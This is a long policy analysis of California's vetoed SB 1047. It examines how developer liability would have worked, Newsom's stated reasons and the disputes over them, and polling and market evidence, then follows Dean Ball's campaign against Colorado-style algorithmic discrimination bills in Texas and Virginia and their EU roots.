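| Main question for the court | Could the company reasonably exclude a hazardous capability? If not, were its safeguards reasonable? | Did its protocol provide reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk? | Did it take reasonable care, and was the risk at release unreasonable? |
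| Before the attack | Penalty for a violation; court order only if there is an imminent risk | The same | Court order if there is a threat of irreparable injury; penalty only if there is an imminent risk |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $20 million, plus 10% of other development costs except labour | The same | $20 million |
| Highest penalty, later violation | $60 million, plus 30% of those costs | The same | $60 million |
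| Damages | For those harmed | For those harmed | Monetary and possibly punitive |

Under the February text, the company's liability would depend on whether it had claimed the exemption. If it had certified that the model lacked hazardous capabilities after ignoring a risk that other developers had identified, its determination would have been unreasonable and the other duties would still have applied. If the determination had been reasonable but wrong, the company would have been exempt and would owe no penalty under the act. This version did not punish every developer whose model caused harm, although critics attacked it for demanding guarantees.

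In June the company could not have claimed an exemption. The Attorney General would have argued that a protocol without the standard test could not provide reasonable assurance, and would very likely have won. The state could have sought the penalty as soon as the company breached its duties, before anyone attacked the network.

Under the final text, the state could again have acted before the attack. If the published protocol, an audit or a whistleblower had revealed the missing test, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to run it or withdraw the model. But the state could have fined the company only once there was harm or an imminent risk.

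Because the penalty applied to "a violation that causes" harm, the Attorney General would have had to persuade the court after the attack that the missing test would have revealed the danger and led the company to add safeguards or hold back the release. Showing that the model had enabled the attack would not have been enough. If the test would have found nothing, the company would have owed no penalty for skipping it.

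The penalty did not depend on a critical harm, so the state could still have sought $20 million if the attack had cost only $450 million and the company had neglected an unreasonable risk of something worse.

It is unclear how many violations the state could have counted. Before any attack, the company might have written an inadequate protocol, skipped a test and released an unreasonably dangerous model. The final text capped the total penalty for "related violations" at $10 million for operators of computing clusters and for auditors, but not for developers. An ambitious prosecutor could have asked for 10 percent for the first breach and 30 percent for each of the others, though a court might well have treated them all as one violation.

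Damages would have mattered much more than the first penalty, which is only about 3 percent of the loss. The Attorney General could recover monetary damages, although the final text does not specify whose losses these would cover. The June committee analysis had described them as damages "to persons aggrieved". Punitive damages would require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, for example that managers knew about the danger and hid it. The electricity company could also sue for negligence, as it could without SB 1047, and might recover the full cost of the damage to its network. Mowshowitz's claim that the exposure already existed is broadly correct for the largest sum at stake.

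The outcome might have been different if the criminals had first fine-tuned the model. Mowshowitz told readers that the original developer remained responsible for any version that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune. But the final definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if they stayed within the compute threshold and their cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, it excluded the cheap modifications that the legislature most wanted to cover. The Attorney General could have answered that the original model had materially enabled the harm, and that developers had to test for the effects of later fine-tuning. That argument would probably have succeeded, but the company's lawyers could have cited a real drafting error.

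## Newsom's veto and the arguments it used

Developers' liability was central to the argument over SB 1047 in its last months, but Newsom did not mention it when he vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that a large model might only be doing something routine. He also wanted more evidence about where the technology was heading, and he worried about the bill's effect on innovation. People had made versions of all these arguments before September, though they did not always reach his conclusion.

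### Size as a measure of danger

Newsom thought the main question in the debate was whether to regulate AI by the cost and computing power of a model or by "the system's actual risks". He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticized compute thresholds in March 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a level at which models became risky, and had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

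Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out smaller models, a gap its critics had helped to create. In February, Ball had cited the rapid progress of small models to warn that the bill's performance test would make it too broad. After Wiener dropped the test in response to critics, Mowshowitz objected that capable models would no longer be covered, but he still wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

The test Wiener removed compared general performance, so even the February text would not have covered some of the "specialized" models Newsom mentioned, such as a small model trained only to design proteins.

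Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues discussed the veto message on the Lawfare podcast that week (*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, 2024). Ball, who took part, said Newsom was "certainly right" that it is hard to identify the right thresholds. His example was OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, after the legislature had finished. They reason at length before replying, which uses computing power while the model is running, but SB 1047 measured the computing power used in training. Ball thought the o1 models probably fell outside the bill although they led the benchmarks. The final text allowed the state to adjust the compute threshold, but a new figure for training would still not have counted the computing power used for reasoning.

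In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true, because a crude measure can miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones. It is harder to see why Newsom preferred no rule to an incomplete one. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that the state could have started with the biggest models and extended the law later.

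### Where a system is deployed

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, reporters whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave the example of a small model that might help run an electrical grid or handle medical records while a bigger one answers customers' questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument of this kind. They wrote that a phishing email is just a regular email, and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. They argued that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. They reasoned similarly about biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. They concluded that defences against misuse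 belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Ng had popularised a simpler version of the argument with his comparison to blenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim in ways that Ng's version did not. They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also allowed exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the context. In May a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system built around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

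Newsom reached a different conclusion from the same premise. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted defences at the places where attackers strike, and wanted companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. Newsom wanted the law to regulate AI according to the setting in which organisations use it, an approach closer to Colorado's discrimination law. Such rules can reach a hospital or a bank, but the people SB 1047's supporters worried about would not obey them. Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten, asking whether terrorists who fine-tuned a Meta model would comply with California's regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't claim to have solved this problem. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse, but wrote that the law had no way to make them.

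Newsom added that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system was involved. Mowshowitz, who answered the message line by line in Don't Worry About the Vase, replied that the bill did not restrict functions. He was right about businesses using a model, since a shop that answered customers' questions with a covered model would have had no duties under the bill. Newsom was right only in the sense that the model's developer would have had the same duties whether its customers were shops or power stations.

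### Evidence and innovation

Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but his veto announcement promised such an analysis of "frontier models" to guide the state in developing safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He seems to have meant a study of what the most advanced models can do and how fast that is changing. He asked Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had opposed the bill, to help lead the work with Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on AI, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its report in 2025.

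In August, Ball had asked for evidence before regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed something closer to Newsom's idea in March. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to that of existing tools, separately for each kind of misuse. They also wanted red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do.

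Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it, but expert support is not a measurement. Ball observed on Lawfare that the whole debate concerned how AI's capabilities would develop, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew much more about this than outsiders. SB 1047 would have reduced that advantage by making developers test their models, publish their safety plans and hire auditors. The veto therefore blocked a source of the evidence Newsom was asking for. Mowshowitz asked why a governor who wanted to restrict uses would not want "to find out what models are capable of".

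Newsom gave the least space in his veto message to what had been the most common objection to the bill, that it would harm innovation. OpenAI had argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California" (quoted by the law firm Linklaters). Li had written in a Fortune op-ed (2024) that it was well-intended but would harm US innovation. Anjney Midha of a16z described startups and investors as "blindsided". Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not explain how the bill would do this or estimate the damage.

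### What Newsom left out

Newsom's veto message also did not mention open source, although Ball and other critics had raised it in almost everything they wrote. After the veto, *Need to Know*, from Chau's newsletter From the New World, still offered readers a "deep dive" on how liability for derivative models hurts open source. The table compares the message with Ball's main positions, including what he said on Lawfare.

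| Ball | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| Developers should not have to answer for what others do with their models | No mention |
| The bill would in time rule out open versions of advanced models | No mention |
| "Reasonable care" and "materially enabled" were too uncertain | No mention |
| A state body would gain broad influence over developers | Describes the Board of Frontier Models without objecting to it |
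| Training compute is a poor guide to capability | Agrees |
| Rules need evidence first | Agrees, but does not want to wait for "a major catastrophe" |
| National security belongs to the federal government | Disagrees: "A California-only approach may well be warranted" |
| Rules for each use of AI would be a mistake | Favours regulating by use |

In his veto message, Newsom rejected two positions common among the bill's opponents: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. Ball and Rozenshtein had defended a version of the second in a joint Lawfare article in June. Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with a veto, because SB 1047 mainly required developers to write, publish and follow such protocols.

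### The dispute over his sincerity

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had given different reasons for hesitating, in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's annual Dreamforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". Fortune (2024) quoted the remark at greater length, including his worry about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community".

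Newsom had said at Dreamforce that he feared the bill would hurt small developers, but his veto message complained that it left them out. Mowshowitz did not believe "for a second" that Newsom had found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. He offered three other explanations: fear for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked whether a single person in California believed the stated reason. She thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill, but not this one, and she blamed lobbyists. Alexander said that nobody wanted the bill rejected for sparing small models.

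Ball also found the message confusing and contradictory. But he took Newsom's promise of more regulation at face value, and warned readers who got their news only from X that the governor had not abandoned the subject. Mowshowitz wrote that Ball was the only person he had seen who thought any of the words were genuine. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon also read the message as showing a real preference for regulating how people use AI over regulating what models can do.

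Ball's reading has good support on that point. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session, many of them on particular uses such as deepfakes or health insurance decisions. There is much weaker evidence that a gap in the bill's coverage decided the veto. Wiener said the governor's office had offered no input while there was still time for changes. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend and said he had proposed amendments that its backers refused.

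The evidence on lobbying is suggestive but inconclusive. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Alexander singled out one of them, the investor Ron Conway, as a close ally of Newsom who had apparently lobbied against the bill, but Alexander's sources were anonymous. Newsom also signed a bill in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for children, which technology industry groups had opposed. SB 1047's supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, lobbied him too.

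KQED's *California Blinks* reported a less conspiratorial explanation from Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego. He thought officials who could not judge the bill's technical effects might have chosen the safer course after so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous. This fits what Newsom said days before the veto, that the bill's fate depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call was".

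Ball named three members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, as opponents of the bill and said he knew of no federal policymaker who had supported it. After the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just complained that the bill ignored small models. Lofgren wrote that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the issue belonged to the federal government. Newsom agreed about the need for empirical data but rejected leaving the issue to the federal government.

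### The poll Ball helped to write

Supporters often cited polls to show that Newsom had gone against the public. The most careful came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. After critics called the institute's earlier questions biased, its director, Daniel Colson, worked out new ones with Ball. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The poll surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

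The main question described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and enforcement by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' fear that the bill would concentrate power and harm open-source AI, and the supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The result was close to the 59 to 20 in AIPI's earlier poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. Mowshowitz concluded that the earlier poll's wording had not distorted its result much.

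But the lead fell from 37 points to 15 when another question in the joint poll listed prominent people on each side and mentioned the burden on startups. On that question, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. The question changed both the names and the arguments, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

Other polls differed far more widely. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found 28 percent for the bill and 46 percent against in August. He told respondents that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". This wording was both hostile and misleading, because the bill's $100 million threshold already excluded such companies. In *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, cited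 an earlier survey that found 77 percent support among California voters.

Poll results ranging from 28 to 77 percent suggest that few voters had a settled opinion about the bill, and Mowshowitz accepted that most had hardly thought about it. The jointly worded poll is good evidence that Californians who heard a fair summary tended to like the bill, but it does not show that many would have held a veto against Newsom. Ball added that the bill's popularity did not show whether it was good.

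Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the poll explained the timing of the veto. Ball had guessed that Newsom chose a Sunday during a San Francisco 49ers football game to attract less attention, and Mowshowitz inferred that Newsom wanted to hide an unpopular decision. A simpler explanation is that the deadline for signing or vetoing bills was the next day.

### What share prices can show

Mowshowitz also used share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 would have badly damaged the AI industry. If investors had believed it, shares in companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen as the bill's chances fell. On 17 September, the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the probability of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. He saw no substantial movement in the share prices that day or on the Monday after the veto, which he called "incompatible"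 with the bill having a substantial effect on the industry as a whole.

That is too strong. If investors expected the bill to reduce a company's value by some percentage, the rise on 17 September should have been about

change in probability × expected loss

If the bill would have cost Nvidia 5 percent of its value, the veto should therefore have raised its share price by about 0.26 × 5 = 1.3 percent. Nvidia's shares often moved by more than that in a day for no clear reason. If the bill would have cost it 20 percent, the rise should have been about 5 percent, which would have been hard to miss. The test is therefore evidence against predictions of disaster for the largest companies, but it cannot detect a moderate cost. Mowshowitz also judged the movements from price charts, without comparing them with the rest of the market.

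Ball thought that after Newsom's remarks the veto was obvious to anyone paying attention, and that bettors had been slow to see it. Mowshowitz answered that, if so, prices should have moved the day Newsom spoke. But Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* held that Newsom had been signalling a veto for months. If investors agreed, prices should not have jumped on any single day.

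Mowshowitz acknowledged that storm damage to the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply the semiconductor industry, could also have affected prices on the Monday. He added that Google and Microsoft might have gained from a law that burdened only a few large companies, and that Meta's investors might have welcomed a reason to stop giving models away. For these reasons he relied mostly on Nvidia, which would lose from any general slowdown in AI. The test provides almost no evidence about startups and university laboratories, the groups critics feared for most, because they have no publicly traded shares.

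### Why both writers feared use-based rules

Ball welcomed the veto and Mowshowitz deplored it, but both were alarmed by the use-based regulation Newsom seemed to prefer. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball argued that such regulation would spread until it covered most of the economy, because legislators who promise to regulate only "high stakes" uses define such terms broadly. He noted that the official definition of "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks. Businesses were still working out what AI was good for, and he expected governments to make them file an assessment every time they tried something new.

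His example was Newsom's own 2023 executive order, under which companies bidding for state contracts had to document "all their uses" of generative AI. On Lawfare a few days later, he described the duty more narrowly, as covering uses relevant to the project in the bid. He still thought a bidder might find it simpler not to use AI for the work.

Rozenshtein disagreed, arguing that regulation by use was the only plausible future. He gave the example of lawyers, who must check that an AI model hasn't invented the cases they cite to a judge, while dentists might need different rules. Ball replied by distinguishing use-based regulation from "conduct-based" regulation, though he admitted nobody else had adopted the distinction. Under conduct-based regulation, legislators would assume that existing law already covers misconduct with AI and add to it only where experience revealed a gap, as it had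 in some states with malicious deepfakes. This narrowed their disagreement, since lawyers already have a duty to check citations. They still differed over whether to go through the economy sector by sector looking for new rules to write.

Mowshowitz shared Ball's fear of the paperwork. He also thought rules on use would not prevent catastrophes, because people can quickly turn a sufficiently capable model to almost any purpose, especially once its weights are public. The state would, he argued, place a heavy burden on ordinary users and get little protection in return. He also expected the rules to drop safeguards that critics had won in SB 1047. Other AI bills, he wrote, mostly told companies to do or prevent something outright, while SB 1047 asked only for reasonable care. Rules on use would also cover small businesses and academics, whom SB 1047 had exempted.

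AB 2013, which Newsom had just signed, applies to generative AI systems regardless of how much money or computing power went into them, although it regulates disclosure and not uses. It requires anyone who makes such a system publicly available to Californians to post a summary of its training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets. The law took effect in January 2026. Mowshowitz noted that it has no exception for open models and that people who substantially modify a model also have to publish the information. He thought it could cause serious trouble for companies that had trained on material without permission.

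Both writers also feared what the bill's disappointed supporters would do next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should ally with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind an omnibus bill. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and urged them not to become a general anti-technology movement. Mowshowitz agreed "110%", though he was willing to compromise with such groups if the resulting bill also dealt with catastrophic risk. Alexander was more tempted by the idea. Socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 more fairly than he expected, and he thought the fight had shown the left that people worried about AI risk would stand up to large technology companies.

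Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law. He and Mowshowitz both blamed the slogan that safety is not a model property for encouraging legislators to regulate every use of AI instead of a few developers. Ball accepted that worse bills were possible. Over the following months he turned to the discrimination bills that legislators in several states were modelling on Colorado's law.

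## The campaign against Colorado-style discrimination bills, 2024 to 2026

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, four days before California's Senate passed SB 1047. According to the National Law Review, he told legislators he was signing with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026. By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in other states were working on their own versions of the Colorado law.

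### How the law worked

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) placed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The definition also included any AI recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision, so a human's final approval did not exempt the system.

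Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". They also had to tell customers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for bias and what its limitations were. If they learned that the system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the Attorney General.

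The law called a business that used such a system a deployer and gave it more duties. A deployer had to take reasonable care, run a risk management programme, and write an impact assessment, then repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment described the system's purpose, its data, the known risks of discrimination and what the business had done about them. The business had to tell people about the system before making the decision. Anyone who got an adverse decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

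A company that did all this was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Businesses with fewer than 50 employees that met certain conditions could skip the programme and the assessment.

Unlike a frontier AI bill, Colorado's law had no compute threshold, and it covered landlords and lenders using ordinary scoring software. It was the kind of use-based regulation that both Ball and Mowshowitz had feared after the veto. Ball wrote that, of all the approaches to AI regulation, it had "the highest chance of becoming America's default approach".

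### Ball on the Texas draft

He wrote that in *California, Hold My Beer*, which Hyperdimensional published in late 2024. The piece discussed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione had drafted but not yet introduced.

The draft was stricter than Colorado's law. Deployers would have had to redo their impact assessments twice a year instead of once, and companies that only distributed models would also have had duties. A new Texas AI Council could have written binding rules, including standards for "ethical" development and deployment. Ball correctly described the Council as far more powerful than SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, which could mostly only issue guidance. But he overstated its power when he wrote that it could regulate effectively all aspects of AI, since the clause he quoted limited it to rules "necessary to administer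 its duties under this chapter".

Ball's strongest criticism was of the draft's list of prohibited systems. One clause banned any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without their express consent. Any language model can tell from an email that its writer is angry, even if the writer is not the user and has not consented. Another clause banned systems capable of inferring sex, race or political opinions from biometric identifiers. Ball argued that this would outlaw GPT-4o, which can tell from a voice that the speaker is a man. He cited a federal agency's policy statement to show that a voice recording is a biometric identifier, but existing Texas law lists voiceprints, and an ordinary recording may not be one. He was still right to call the result absurd, because the drafters had banned a capability when they presumably meant to ban a practice.

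Ball was less reliable on what counted as AI. The draft exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets unless they were used in a consequential decision, and he inferred that a spreadsheet of job applicants was at least arguably regulated. But the draft defined an AI system as one that learns "by analyzing how the environment is affected by prior actions", which an ordinary spreadsheet doesn't do, so losing the exemption would not make it an AI system. He also asked whether an electrician who used a language model to write bids might have to comply. By his own account, the draft exempted small businesses, very roughly those with revenue below $7.5 million, which would have included most electricians.

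The draft also exempted open-weight models if the developer took "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody could use them as high-risk systems. Ball doubted that any model would qualify. A general-purpose model can rank job applicants, so open-source developers would have had much the same problem as with SB 1047's rules on derivative models.

### Disparate impact

Ball's main legal objection was to disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal discrimination because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent. The Texas draft and Colorado's law both included it. Ball told readers that algorithmic discrimination would exist "purely if a differential impact on a protected group can be shown". But the definition he had just quoted covered only an "unlawful" impact "in violation of the laws of this state or federal law".

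Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and software shortlists 28 of the men and 12 of the women. The selection rates are 14 percent and 6 percent, so a woman's chance is

0.06 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.43

of a man's. Federal guidelines adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But under federal employment law, the employer can still win by showing that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless there was a less discriminatory alternative that it refused to adopt. If the software selected people who held a licence the job required, the result would probably be lawful.

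Ball was right that the bills made companies think about effects as well as intentions, and that this is expensive when effects are hard to predict. A company can't know in advance how a language model will treat every group in every kind of decision. But the bills did not make every statistical difference illegal, though his readers might have concluded that they did.

### Filtering résumés with a chatbot

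In February 2025, Hyperdimensional published *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, in which Ball listed ten states considering laws substantially similar to Colorado's. He began by writing that more than a dozen states were "implementing" such laws, although only Colorado had passed one.

To show how uncertain the definitions were, he imagined using ChatGPT to filter résumés. It would determine what the person making the final decision saw, but would not make the decision itself. He answered "Maybe!" to the question of whether this made it a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

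Colorado's law plainly covered the use of a chatbot to screen job applicants. A Denver firm of 80 people might receive 400 résumés, have a chatbot choose 40, and have a manager read only those. The chatbot's list assists in the decision and can alter its outcome, since the other 360 applicants are denied an employment opportunity before anyone reads their applications. The firm would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment. It would also have had to notify all 400 applicants beforehand and explain to each of the 360 how the chatbot had contributed to the rejection. If many of them had appealed to a human reviewer, the firm would have lost much of the time it had saved by using the chatbot.

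A firm of 20 people could have skipped the programme and the assessment only if it used the chatbot for purposes its developer had disclosed as intended. It would not have qualified for this exemption if it used the chatbot for hiring against the developer's advice. Developers had a reason to give that advice, because their own duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses.

Ball's "maybe" fits Virginia's House Bill 2094 much better. The version the legislature passed covered systems "specifically intended" to make or substantially influence such decisions, and a general-purpose chatbot is not specifically intended for that. It also exempted preparatory tasks, and an employer could have argued that filtering was one. Ball's other example was harder to resolve under any of the bills. He asked about an employer that advertises a job on a social media platform whose algorithm happens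 to show it mostly to white and Asian men. The algorithm determines who learns of the job, but a court would have had to settle whether showing someone an advertisement is a decision about an employment opportunity.

### How much came from Europe

Ball argued that the state bills imported major parts of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. His best evidence was a comparison of the exemptions in Virginia's bill with those in the Act. The table adds Colorado's exemptions.

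| A system is not high-risk if it is meant to | EU AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Yes, if it does not replace or influence human assessment without proper review | Yes, with no such condition | Yes, if it does not replace or influence human assessment without sufficient review |
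| perform a task preparatory to an assessment | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows are worded identically in Virginia and Europe, so someone clearly copied them. But these clauses exempt systems from regulation. Virginia's drafters copied all four and dropped the condition about human review, which exempted more software than Colorado or the EU did.

Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the two laws at length in CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*. She found further borrowing, including the rules on labelling AI-generated content. She also traced the idea of a consequential decision to the EU's privacy regulation, which the AI Act's negotiators had considered following and had not. (She writes that Colorado's law had the first two exemptions on the list, when it had the first and third.)

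Caroli nevertheless thought it "simply factually incorrect" to equate the bills with the Act. The Act has almost 90,000 words and Virginia's bill had 6,000. By her count, the Act sets nine requirements for each high-risk system and ten more obligations for its developer, while Virginia's bill gave developers two. Fines for breaching the Act's high-risk rules reach €15 million, while Virginia's bill capped fines at $10,000 per violation.

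Ball's claim that the bills descended from the EU's AI Act is well supported, but his claim that they were similarly burdensome is not. He asked whether biased hospital software justified "the imposition of the AI Act on the American economy", but none of these bills came near the Act's burden on developers. The burden on deployers was closer. Virginia's bill gave them three obligations, compared with four in the Act, and Caroli worried about a school trying to follow a fifty-page technical standard. She also supported Ball on scope. Virginia and Colorado had both left autonomy and adaptiveness out of the international definition of AI that they borrowed, so their laws could cover decades-old software.

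### The 17 percent figure

Ball's only estimate of what the bills would cost came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that had studied the AI Act for the European Commission. He wrote that CEPS had estimated the Act could add as much as 17 percent to "any corporate spending on AI", though 5 to 15 percent would be more normal.

Neither number means that. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the think tank explained that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements already. The range of 5 to 15 percent is the Commission's estimate of how many AI systems are high-risk, and CEPS had assumed 10 percent. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of spending, the highest cost across all AI spending is

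0.10 × 17% = 1.7%

and companies that already test their systems would pay less. CEPS published its explanation more than three years before Ball's post, because another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had made the same mistake with the 17 percent and arrived at a cost of more than €30 billion.

Ball's conclusion depended on the misreading. He wrote that the bills would be among the most significant technology policies of his lifetime even if their costs were "at the low end", but the low end was not a cost estimate.

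His point about the study's age was fair. It predates ChatGPT, and if millions of businesses use chatbots for tasks that touch on hiring or lending, the high-risk share could be well above 10 percent. CEPS itself acknowledged that researchers could challenge its 10 percent assumption. A percentage of spending is also a poor guide to the burden on small companies, because much of the cost is fixed. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The state bills did not require such a system, but writing a risk programme takes a similar amount of work whether a company has 60 employees or 6,000.

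### Private lawsuits

Ball warned that the bills could be worse than the EU's law in one respect, because America is more litigious. He said the Virginia and New Mexico bills had a private right of action, which would let anyone harmed sue.

Ball's warning about private lawsuits was wrong about the bill Virginia's legislature passed. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce that bill, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The Senate approved it on 19 February, about a week after Ball's post. The version closest to his post was a substitute that a House committee had proposed on 27 January, and a right to sue could have been removed between that version and the final one. Colorado's law explicitly ruled out private suits.

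### The Future of Privacy Forum

The bills were so similar that Ball looked for a common source. He traced them to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit funded largely by companies, which convened a working group of state legislators on AI. In the Texas post he wrote that a "well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted the core of the bill. By February he wrote more cautiously that it was impossible to say who had led the work, but hard to believe that the Forum had been an entirely neutral facilitator.

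The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described the group as a coalition of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, with a steering committee chaired by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut. The committee included the sponsors of the Colorado, Texas and Virginia bills. Ball claimed that nearly every legislator on it had introduced a discrimination bill. Of the ten members, five came from Colorado or states on Ball's list, and a sixth came from New York, which had a similar bill. The other four came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota.

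On 25 February 2025 the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied to unnamed critics. He denied that the Forum worked to import European-style regulation and said it had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had written with help from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He then announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group.

The wording of the Texas bill shows that its drafters worked from Colorado's law or from a source the two shared. Both the bill and the law exempt certain chatbots that are subject to an "accepted use policy" against discriminatory or harmful content, where companies would normally say "acceptable use policy." But Colorado's law was public, so anyone could have copied it without the Forum's help. The lawmakers were also open about cooperating. In a joint statement, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working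 Group said it would release draft models of legislation by January 2025, and that a model written by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest. Ball was right that the resemblance was no accident, but his earlier claim that the Forum had drafted the Texas bill has no comparable support.

### The case for the bills

Discrimination by software was illegal before any of these bills, and Ball argued that companies could correct it under existing law once somebody found it. But a job applicant rejected by software usually doesn't know that software was involved, or that it rejected other people like her, so she has no reason to bring the claim that existing law allows. The Colorado law's notices, explanations and appeals would have given her that information, and its impact assessments would have made the company look for discrimination first.

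Ball gave an example that supports this argument. Hospitals had used a system trained on past spending to recommend care, and because they had spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. No individual patient could have detected that. He added that testing often catches such faults before a system is in use, but this is as much a reason to require testing as to leave it voluntary, because the law is meant for companies that don't already test. His main evidence that the problem was small was a Washington Post survey that had found eight false arrests due to facial recognition, which has little bearing on hiring, lending or insurance.

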